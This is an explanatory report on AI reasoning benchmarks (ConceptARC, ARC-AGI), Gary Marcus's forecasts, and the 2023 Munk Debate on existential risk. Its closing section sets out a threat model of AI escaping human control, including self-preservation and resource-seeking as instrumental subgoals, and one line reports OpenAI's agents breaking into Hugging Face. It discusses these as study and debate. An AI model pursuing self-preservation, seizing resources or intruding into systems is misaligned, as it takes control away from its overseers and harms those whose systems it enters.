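GPT-4's errors on the grids of digits are harder to explain by trouble with counting. A simple grid has 2 2 2 in the top row, 5 5 5 in the middle row, and 6 6 and a blank in the bottom row. GPT-4 solved 81 per cent of the original grids, against 72 per cent for people. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to other positions, people scored 77 per cent and GPT-4 fell to 48 per cent, although it had correctly located the blank in a simple check. GPT-4's score may have dropped so much because a blank at the end is the natural place for a system that continues text. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected people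 or models, so the models were not brittle in every respect.

In the story problems, GPT-4 chose the better analogy 18 times out of 18 when that answer came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People chose correctly 78 per cent of the time in either order.

The GPT models of 2023 relied heavily on familiar arrangements when they answered immediately. Given room to work through the problem and a tool, GPT-4 did about as well as people on the same kind of reordered alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and models trained for it, because they were testing a claim about unaided answers. Their approach is a reasonable way to study what a model has absorbed from text, but we learn much less from it about AI agents, which normally have both room to work and tools.

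### ConceptARC and the intended rule

Mitchell's group also works with coloured grids. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Chollet meant the puzzles to need only knowledge that people have from early on, such as what an object is, simple counting and basic geometry.

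Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Vikram Odouard and Mitchell worried that ARC might be too hard to be useful, so for *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) they designed easier puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles and each puzzle has three test grids, making 480 tests. A solver that really has the concept "inside" should be able to apply it in all ten puzzles, whatever the shapes and colours.

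*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mitchell's group, used the puzzles to test three models trained to reason at length. The models received the grids either as pictures or as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. The human scores come from the 2023 participants, who saw pictures. All scores are for a single attempt.

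| Solver | Numbers | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

By the usual measure, o3 outperformed people. The researchers also asked every solver to state its rule in words, and sorted the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This happened to fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the rarest values and return the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

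When o3 and Gemini were given the tasks as numbers and could run Python code, about 27 per cent of their correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people. The models also tended to write rules about cells, rows and values, while people wrote about objects and shapes.

The human figure is uncertain. For about 19 per cent of people's correct answers, the researchers could not classify the rule because it was missing or unclear. If all of those rules had been unintended too, the human share would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller than 20 points. The models' figures are also uncertain, because a model may not have used the rule it stated. However, the answer followed the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked.

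When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the scores instead understated the models' ability to abstract. With Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but a correct grid for only 29 per cent. Part of its trouble was seeing the grid, and the models often got even the grid's size wrong. The researchers deserve credit for reporting this, since they had been looking for weaknesses that the scores hid.

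### How the ARC scores rose

In the 2024 public competition, ARC's organisers offered $600,000 for a program that solved 85 per cent of the hidden puzzles, and the best entry reached about 54 per cent. Soon afterwards, a preview of o3 scored 88 per cent on a different hidden set, and Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough. People average 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set, according to Beger and colleagues. The original benchmark is now called ARC-AGI-1, because the organisers have twice replaced it with a harder version.

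| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | OpenAI's own table | 95% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness using OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

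*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) presented the first replacement. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives the starting score of 3 per cent and an average of 60 per cent for ordinary people. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and the best reached 24 per cent. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contest, wrote at the time that artificial general intelligence would still need new ideas. The company itself reported the score of 95 per cent less than a year later.

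ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces static puzzles with interactive environments, all of which people can solve. A month earlier, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, listed interactive learning among the unsolved problems. The ARC Prize Foundation provides the scores for ARC-AGI-3 and published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

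GPT-6 Astra received both September scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that passes it information and carries out its moves. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so its score of 62.7 per cent is the one to compare with July's 30 per cent. The other harness lets the model use features that OpenAI designed for managing what it keeps in view during a long task, and its score was 37 points higher. A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. The higher score shows what GPT-6 Astra can do when its developer equips it well.

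### What survives the gains

Systems built on language models can now infer a rule from a few examples. The 2023 ConceptARC paper said that ARC demanded a flexibility that had "not yet been achieved in AI". Mitchell did not predict when AI would achieve it, so the statement was not a failed forecast, but anyone who took it to describe a lasting limit was mistaken. She admitted this year that the progress had surprised her too.

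High scores do not show how a system reached them, and practice may have contributed. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 per cent, while a person sees three or four. Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the public ARC-AGI puzzles after replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@". Over two runs, its average fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues concluded that the model had become too closely fitted to the usual format. The experiment is preliminary, and the software may also split symbols into tokens less conveniently than digits, which could have lowered the scores. Even so, GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1, so most of its performance on that test did not depend on the digits.

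In Mitchell's latest test, *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave five models the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and tested whether they could use each puzzle's rule in five ways besides producing the correct grid. A model had to write a program for the rule, tell genuine examples from faulty ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work back from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. When they had only to produce the correct grid, the three strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles. The five models each passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand.

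Some of this drop would occur even if the model failed each test independently. A model that passed each test 85 per cent of the time would pass all five only 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent, of the time. The researchers therefore returned to 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Giving it five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while repeating the same test five times exposed one in 20.2 per cent. Varying the test catches more failures, but most of those it catches are due to ordinary unreliability.

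The researchers also find that when a model had written a correct program but then gave a wrong answer elsewhere, that answer agreed with its program only 21 per cent of the time. They call this a sign of merely apparent understanding, in which models contradict rules they have correctly stated. The low figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. It does show that the models had often found the right rule and then misapplied it, as people also do.

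The greatest weakness of *PotARCin* is that no group of people took the five-part test. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three team members other than its author could produce the output grid. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but not how often ordinary people would pass all five tests, and without that number nobody can say whether 8 per cent is poor. The models also mostly ran at low effort, and GPT-6 Astra was not among them. The paper's conclusion that ARC-AGI-1 "should not be regarded as fully 'solved'" is fair if it refers to how flexibly the tested models use a rule, but it would be rash to extend it to their successors.

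*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal states of models as they read 1,600 new puzzles on Mitchell's 16 concepts, each with ten test grids. Two members of her group took part, though Mitchell is not an author. The researchers found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to produce similar states even when the puzzles looked different. In one model, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure was 72 per cent when the researchers compared only puzzles of similar appearance. This is evidence of a kind of abstraction, though one organised more by operation than by concepts such as "inside". The researchers note that they have not shown that the models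 use these states to find their answers.

The best model in that study, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the test grids. It got at least one of the ten right on 93 per cent of the puzzles, and all ten right on only 23 per cent. The last figure shows the brittleness Mitchell describes, which matters a great deal to a hospital that wants to rely on such a system. But brittleness does little to protect a computer network, because an attacker that can try ten times needs to succeed only once.

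## Gary Marcus's predictions about deep learning

Gary Marcus explains this kind of brittleness with an idea that goes back to experiments he ran in 1997, and he has used it to forecast what AI would and would not be able to do. He publishes his forecasts in his newsletter and later grades them, so he risks being proved wrong in public, which most of his fellow critics avoid. He has predicted the unreliability of AI systems well and the pace of progress badly.

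### Even numbers and odd numbers

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. Marcus (2018) argues in *Deep Learning* that neural networks are good at interpolation, which means answering cases that lie among the examples they have seen, but bad at extrapolation, which means answering cases that lie outside those examples.

Marcus's 1997 experiments used small networks and a very simple rule, f(x) = x, which returns the number it is given. The networks had input units for 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the number 12 (8 + 4, or 1100 in binary) switched on the units for 8 and 4. Marcus trained the networks only on even numbers. They learned these and also gave the right output for some even numbers they hadn't been trained on, such as 6 and 14. When he gave them 15, they output 14.

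This happened because every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the input unit for the last digit was off in every training example. Back-propagation changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it starts from, so the connections from that input unit never changed. The output unit for the last digit learned to stay off. The number 15 went in as 1111 and came out as 1110, which is 14. Adding more units or layers didn't help.

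Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks lack the operations over variables that let people apply a rule to new cases. His Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) explains the idea using algebra, which has variables such as x, operations such as addition, and bindings, which give a variable its value. Anyone who knows that x = y + 2 and that y = 12 can bind y to 12 and get 14, and the same procedure works for a number nobody has tried in that equation. Ordinary computer programs work this way too. Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which have these operations.

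The experiment is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. "Copy the number" and "round down to the nearest even number" fit the training examples equally well. People choose copying because it is simpler and because they have seen odd numbers before. The networks' real weakness was that they were not biased toward the simpler rule. Similarly, models in the ConceptARC study sometimes found a strange rule that happened to fit.

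It is also hard to say what lies outside a system's training data when that data includes a large part of what people have written. In 2018 Marcus thought that deep learning could not learn a concept from a definition. He invented the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21, and pointed out that a person who hears the definition once knows whether she has any schmisters. Today's chatbots can apply a new definition after seeing it once, too. Marcus also thought that no training set would teach a machine how to free a rope from bicycle spokes, but chatbots now give sensible advice on such problems.

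### Decoding a sentence

The strongest measurements supporting Marcus's view come from other cognitive scientists. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues, including Thomas Griffiths of Princeton, reasoned that a system trained on next-word prediction, or autoregression, should do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". People often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers online. The researchers took sentences from a news site, made a second set by swapping in less likely words, and a third by shuffling the words of the second into nonsense. Decoding takes the same steps for all three. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary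 sentences correctly and 13 per cent of the nonsense ones.

The rarity of the task also mattered. Decoding a shift of 12 is no harder than decoding a shift of 13, but a shift of 12 is over 100 times rarer online. GPT-4 decoded one shift-12 message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

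McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of an output is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output), where the first term is how well the output fits the coded message and the second is how common it is as text. A system that has fully mastered the cipher gives every wrong sentence a fit of zero, so it doesn't matter how common the sentence is. But suppose a slightly unsure system gives the right sentence a fit of 0.6 and a wrong one a fit of 0.1, and the wrong one is 20 times as common. The wrong sentence then scores 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right one 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the wrong sentence is the more probable output.

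This supports Marcus, because a person who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 12 by the same method. But the researchers say only that some tasks are harder for language models, not impossible. They asked for immediate answers, knowing that step-by-step prompting would raise the scores. GPT-4 also decoded 13 per cent of the nonsense sentences, which it can't have done from familiarity with the text, so it must have learned part of the method.

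A year later the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1, which the company had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. Its accuracy on the least likely sentences was about the same as GPT-4's had been on ordinary English. It made acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for first letters, although other models had done much worse with second letters. The gap between common and uncommon versions of a task returned when the researchers made the tasks more difficult, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. They concluded that training for reasoning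 had reduced the problem but might not have removed it.

The version of o1 they tested is now two years old. A more recent paper, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), looks at long chains of exact steps, each of which changes something the model has to track. It estimates that accuracy without tools drops to one half at about 20 steps. A small error rate is enough to cause this, since a model that gets each step right 96.6 per cent of the time gets 20 in a row right only about half the time. The paper recommends that models hand such work to a tool, such as a program that does the steps exactly. McCoy and colleagues had suggested the same, and it is close to the hybrid Marcus wants.

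### The wall

Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". His 2022 essay is titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", but in the text he is more cautious, suggesting that the field may be running into the limits of scaling and "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". Scaling means improving models with more data, larger networks and more computing power.

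OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that their models predicted text better when trained on more data, and people had begun to call such regularities scaling laws. Marcus pointed out that these laws are only observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might stop holding. They also describe how well models predict words, which he does not regard as a measure of comprehension. He noted that DeepMind and others had just reported that models larger than GPT-3 did not improve much on some tests of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a program written entirely in the old symbolic style beat the best deep learning entries by a score of three to one.

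Whether AI then hit a wall depends on how one measures progress. Two measures cover the period well, though neither existed when Marcus wrote the essay.

### Two measures of progress

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each test, so that the model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27 per cent, one at 150 should score 73 per cent, and one at 167 should score 94 per cent. At that level the test barely distinguishes between strong models, but Epoch can extend the index with harder tests as long as some models have taken both the old and the new ones.

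METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model try the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success.

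| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR time horizon (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Neither column shows a wall, so the 2022 headline, taken literally, was badly wrong about the next four years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated the doubling time at a little over four months.

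Both measures have limits. A gain of ten points on Epoch's measure doesn't correspond to any fixed gain in usefulness, and companies can train their models for the kinds of test it includes. Because it averages many tests, it also hides the particular weaknesses that Marcus writes about. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Its tasks are also tidier than most office work.

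Marcus's critics tend to overlook that the METR figure is for a 50 per cent success rate. The chance of success on a task of length t is roughly 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. If b is 1 and h is 16 hours, the model succeeds on 16-hour tasks half the time and on four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent success rate, the task has to be under ten minutes. The real curves differ from this example but have the same general shape, so a model can improve very quickly and still be too unreliable to do a long and important job unsupervised.

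### The forecasts

Marcus says that AI systems will stay unreliable, that progress will slow or stop, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has not arrived and won't arrive soon. People often treat these claims as a single opinion, and he sometimes writes as if they were, but any of them could be true without the others, so they are easier to judge separately. The table lists the forecasts that can be checked, along with one about business.

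| Date | Claim | About | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | Progress | Wrong on both measures |
| March 2022 | Scaling is perhaps near "diminishing returns" | Progress | Wrong for AI as a whole; disputed for larger pretraining runs alone |
| April 2024 | AI will not be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | AGI | Right |
| December 2024 | AI agents will be "far from reliable" in 2025, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Reliability | Largely right |
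| December 2024 | No system will solve more than 4 of the 10 tasks in his wager during 2025 | AGI | Right by his own count |
| December 2024 | The valuations of big AI companies could well start to fall in 2025 | Business | Wrong for OpenAI |
| December 2024 | AI will do fewer than 8 of the 10 tasks by the end of 2027 | AGI | Open; a panel of judges will decide |
| End of 2025 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | AGI | Open; depends on the definition |
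| September 2026 | AI has solved "approximately zero" of the 10 tasks | AGI | Probably too low; no ruling |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra is not AGI | AGI | Depends on the definition |

Marcus made his April 2024 forecast in reply to Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stakes of a bet against Musk's guess to ten million dollars. Musk never accepted, and has since predicted that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus has offered to bet against that too.

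Most of the December 2024 forecasts come from Marcus's *Review of past predictions*, which lists 25 for 2025, sorted into high, medium and low confidence. A year later, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. His scoring is mostly fair, but many of the predictions were easy. In nine of the 17, he predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, hallucinations or light regulation in the United States. Such predictions usually come true, and because Marcus attached no probabilities, his score can't give him extra credit for the harder ones. His medium-confidence forecasts were riskier and less accurate.

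Marcus's forecast about AI agents was one of his accurate ones. Companies had promised that agents would join the workforce in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport concludes that they fell far short, and describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu. The exception was programming, where tools such as Claude Code worked well, and Marcus had allowed for an exception of that kind.

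Marcus has been wrong about investment in AI, and has partly admitted it. In the 2024 review he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had just valued OpenAI at over 150 billion dollars. He has said since 2023 that OpenAI might become the WeWork of AI, referring to the office-rental company whose value collapsed, and Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’* reports that he repeated this on CNBC. According to Reuters (September 2026), OpenAI's valuation reached 852 billion dollars in March, and the company is now trying to raise money at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion. The WeWork forecast has no date, so it can't be proved wrong. The same is true of his prediction for 2026 that valuations "may go up before they fall".

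### The wager with Miles Brundage

The wager is a much better test, because it has a deadline and judges. On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed on ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months before. Some of the tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* are things that ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within a few hours. Others need an expert, such as writing legal briefs with no invented cases or more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

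Under Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, Marcus gives 2,000 dollars to a charity Brundage chooses if AI can do eight of the listed tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage gives 20,000 dollars to a charity Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

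The design favours Marcus. He and Brundage class four of the tasks as suitable for ordinary adults, two as needing an expert, and four as at the limit of what the most gifted people can do. A system that completed all six tasks in the first two groups would still lose, because it also needs at least two from the hardest group. One reader commented under the post that the hardest tasks went well beyond what he would expect of AGI, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. But Brundage accepted the terms, and they have since become easier in one respect. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task of translating arbitrary proofs into a form a computer can check, Marcus and Brundage limited it to 20 papers that rely on theorems already in the formal libraries, though AI must get all 20 right.

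Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote on 2 September that the number of tasks solved "still looks to be approximately zero". No judge has ruled on this claim, and it is defensible because the tasks are strictly worded, with terms such as "reliably" and "almost any", but the number still looks too low. The next day ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, which are a fair approximation of the video game task. Forecasters on the early Metaculus page also gave a 99 per cent chance that AI would be able to read a novel and answer questions about it reliably before 2030. Marcus may well win the wager with five or six tasks solved, in which case his forecast would be right, but his claims about progress along the way would have been wrong.

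### The charge that the claims move

The critics' best argument against Marcus is that he retreats to a weaker claim when a strong one fails. A reader of his newsletter made the case by pointing out that GPT-4, a significant advance over GPT-3, came out a year after Marcus's March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall."

Marcus answered in an interview with Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. His writing partly supports this. He wrote in 2018 that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it to reach AGI, so he did not invent the weaker claim after GPT-4 appeared. The 2022 essay also argues at length that better word prediction is not the same as comprehension.

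But the essay also made the stronger claim, which he has since reworded. In 2022 he wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". In his review at the end of 2024, he wrote that he had predicted pure scaling would "eventually" start to run out, and he counted remarks by industry insiders that November and December as confirmation. "Eventually" is a different forecast from "already", and those remarks came about two and a half years after the essay. He also narrowed the subject from deep learning, in the essay's title, to pure scaling of language models, in the review.

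The narrower claim may be true. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools, and neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizon measures how much the same companies would have gained from larger pretraining runs alone. But that claim only concerns pretraining. Reinforcement learning also trains a deep neural network by adjusting its connections, so its success seems hard to reconcile with the statement that deep learning was hitting a wall.

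The charge that Marcus moves the goalposts is weakest for his tests. In 2018 he proposed that a machine should watch an arbitrary video and answer open-ended questions about it, and his later wager with Brundage includes almost the same task. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), in a public offer to bet Musk, asked for a system that could write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and the wager repeats that wording. Marcus and Brundage dropped an item about cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen because they wanted to leave out hardware. The earlier items have changed little, but the later list is harder to pass as a whole because it includes prizewinning books, screenplays and discoveries.

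Marcus thinks the companies have moved toward his position. In an interview described in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he says that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with traditional programming, the hybrid he asked for, and that nobody wants to admit it. The column also cites evidence that supports him. After Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code in March 2026, researchers estimated that 98.4 per cent of it was infrastructure around the basic agent loop.

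That figure doesn't measure what the infrastructure contributes, since the model's billions of parameters are not part of the code. The infrastructure also doesn't do the job Marcus wanted symbols to do, which was to handle reasoning and abstract knowledge. The columnist explains that older expert systems contained a specialist's knowledge as rules, whereas in an agent the model supplies the knowledge and the program around it manages permissions, tools and memory. The columnist, who builds such systems for companies, adds that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose its way. Marcus was right that networks would work better with ordinary programs around them, though the network could do most of the thinking, as his opponents said.

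### Doubt about capability and worry about risk

In 2018 Marcus, who thinks that AI is overrated, wrote that apocalyptic fears about it still seemed like science fiction, and that his largest fear was that the field would get stuck on one limited method.

In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He asked for a safety review before AI systems are widely released, like the one for new drugs, and for an agency with the power to recall them afterwards. He also asked for funding for research into AI that could reason about what it was saying.

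Marcus had not become more impressed by the technology. He worries that companies are giving millions of people unreliable systems, which can do harm on that scale without being intelligent. In December 2022 he predicted deaths associated with chatbots, and he considers that a case in 2023 proved him right. He also predicted a flood of AI-generated misinformation, but admits that its effects have so far been smaller than he feared. For 2025 he forecast, with low confidence, a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about half a year after the forecast period ended.

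According to the text of the wager, Marcus also worries about rapid technical progress in AI unless it comes with major progress on aligning AI with human values. He has continued to write about regulation. An article he co-wrote in May 2026, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, says that the United States has 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any of them.

Marcus's policy proposals set him apart from people who use his arguments to dismiss the whole subject. If AI really had hit a wall in 2022, regulators could have taken their time and planned for systems like GPT-3. If models were going to become much more capable but stay unreliable, regulators needed to prepare for agents that could do days of work and go wrong in unforeseen ways. His proposals suit the second scenario much better than his most famous headline, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall," does.

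## The 2023 Munk Debate on existential risk

Melanie Mitchell shares many of Marcus's doubts about language models but drew a much more reassuring conclusion from them. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, she argued that AI is not an existential threat, partly because the systems are tools with no desires of their own. A claim about what models are supports a claim about risk only with other assumptions, several of which became explicit in the debate.

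### The motion and the vote

At a Munk Debate, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains support wins. The motion on 22 June 2023 was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, took "existential threat" to mean the end of human civilisation, or damage from which it could never recover. That is a high bar for severity, but the motion had no deadline or minimum probability.

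Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for the motion. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had led the call for a pause that Marcus signed. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined Mitchell in opposing the motion. The Hub, a Canadian news site, published interviews that Griffiths recorded with all four just before they went on stage.

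Bengio mainly feared that AI smarter than people would become easy to obtain, and that someone would almost certainly instruct it, deliberately or not, in a way that led to catastrophe. He did not think GPT-4 itself was dangerous, and he did not know whether superhuman systems were three years away or thirty. He thought the timing made little difference, because societies take decades to prepare, as they have with climate change.

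Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing forests for money. Someone might order an obedient system to kill as many people as possible. Companies, armies and governments that hand decisions to AI might also outcompete those that don't, until people are no longer in control or needed.

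LeCun thought AI safety was an engineering problem like making turbojets safe, which nobody could have solved in 1930. He expected developers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and improve them step by step. He thought people would not build AI if it proved impossible to make safe, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. He also argued that machines would not want to dominate anyone, because that drive comes from our evolution as a social species. A week earlier, he had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Fortune).

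Mitchell disagreed with LeCun about many things, including how soon human-level AI might arrive. She told Griffiths that nobody could say what AI would be like in 500 years, but that present systems "have no agency of their own". AI could spread disinformation, reinforce biases and perhaps disrupt economies, but she did not consider any of these an existential threat. She also thought that talk of extinction was good marketing for AI companies and could deprive people of some of the technology's benefits.

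Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organisers' page for the event, records a 3-point swing to the opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, and declares them the winners, although the swing left 64 per cent of the audience in favour of the motion.

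The swing is also too small to mean much. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and the number of replies is unknown. Even a random sample of 500 would have a standard error of about 2 points. Munk Debates (2023) announced six days later that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing cannot establish that, because it would have been the same if 10 per cent had moved one way and 7 per cent the other.

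### Five premises

The argument that AI could escape human control is easier to assess as a list of premises:

1. AI systems become much more capable than people at things that give people power, such as research, planning and persuasion.
2. These systems pursue goals over long series of actions.
3. The goals of at least some of them differ from what people want in ways that matter.
4. Those systems gain the means to get their way, such as money, computers, weapons or influence.
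5. People fail to stop them in time.

If all five premises are true, humanity permanently loses control and may die out. Someone who gives each premise a 60 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. At 90 per cent for each premise, the result is 59 per cent, and at 30 per cent it is about 0.2 per cent. Fairly ordinary disagreements about the premises therefore lead to very different estimates of the conclusion, and anyone who can firmly reject one premise can dismiss this route to disaster.

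The third premise relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a chess program gives each position a score and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search will look for ways to lose, and will be just as good at it. The thesis implies only that an intelligent system with bad goals is possible. It gives no reason to think that one is likely, but it undermines the hope that enough intelligence would make a machine kind.

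The fourth premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help achieve most goals. Griffiths asked why a machine without human intentions would want to harm anyone. Bengio answered that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, since a system must survive long enough to achieve its goal, and that controlling its surroundings may come next. On this account, a machine could cause harm by pursuing its task, even if it had no desire to harm anyone.

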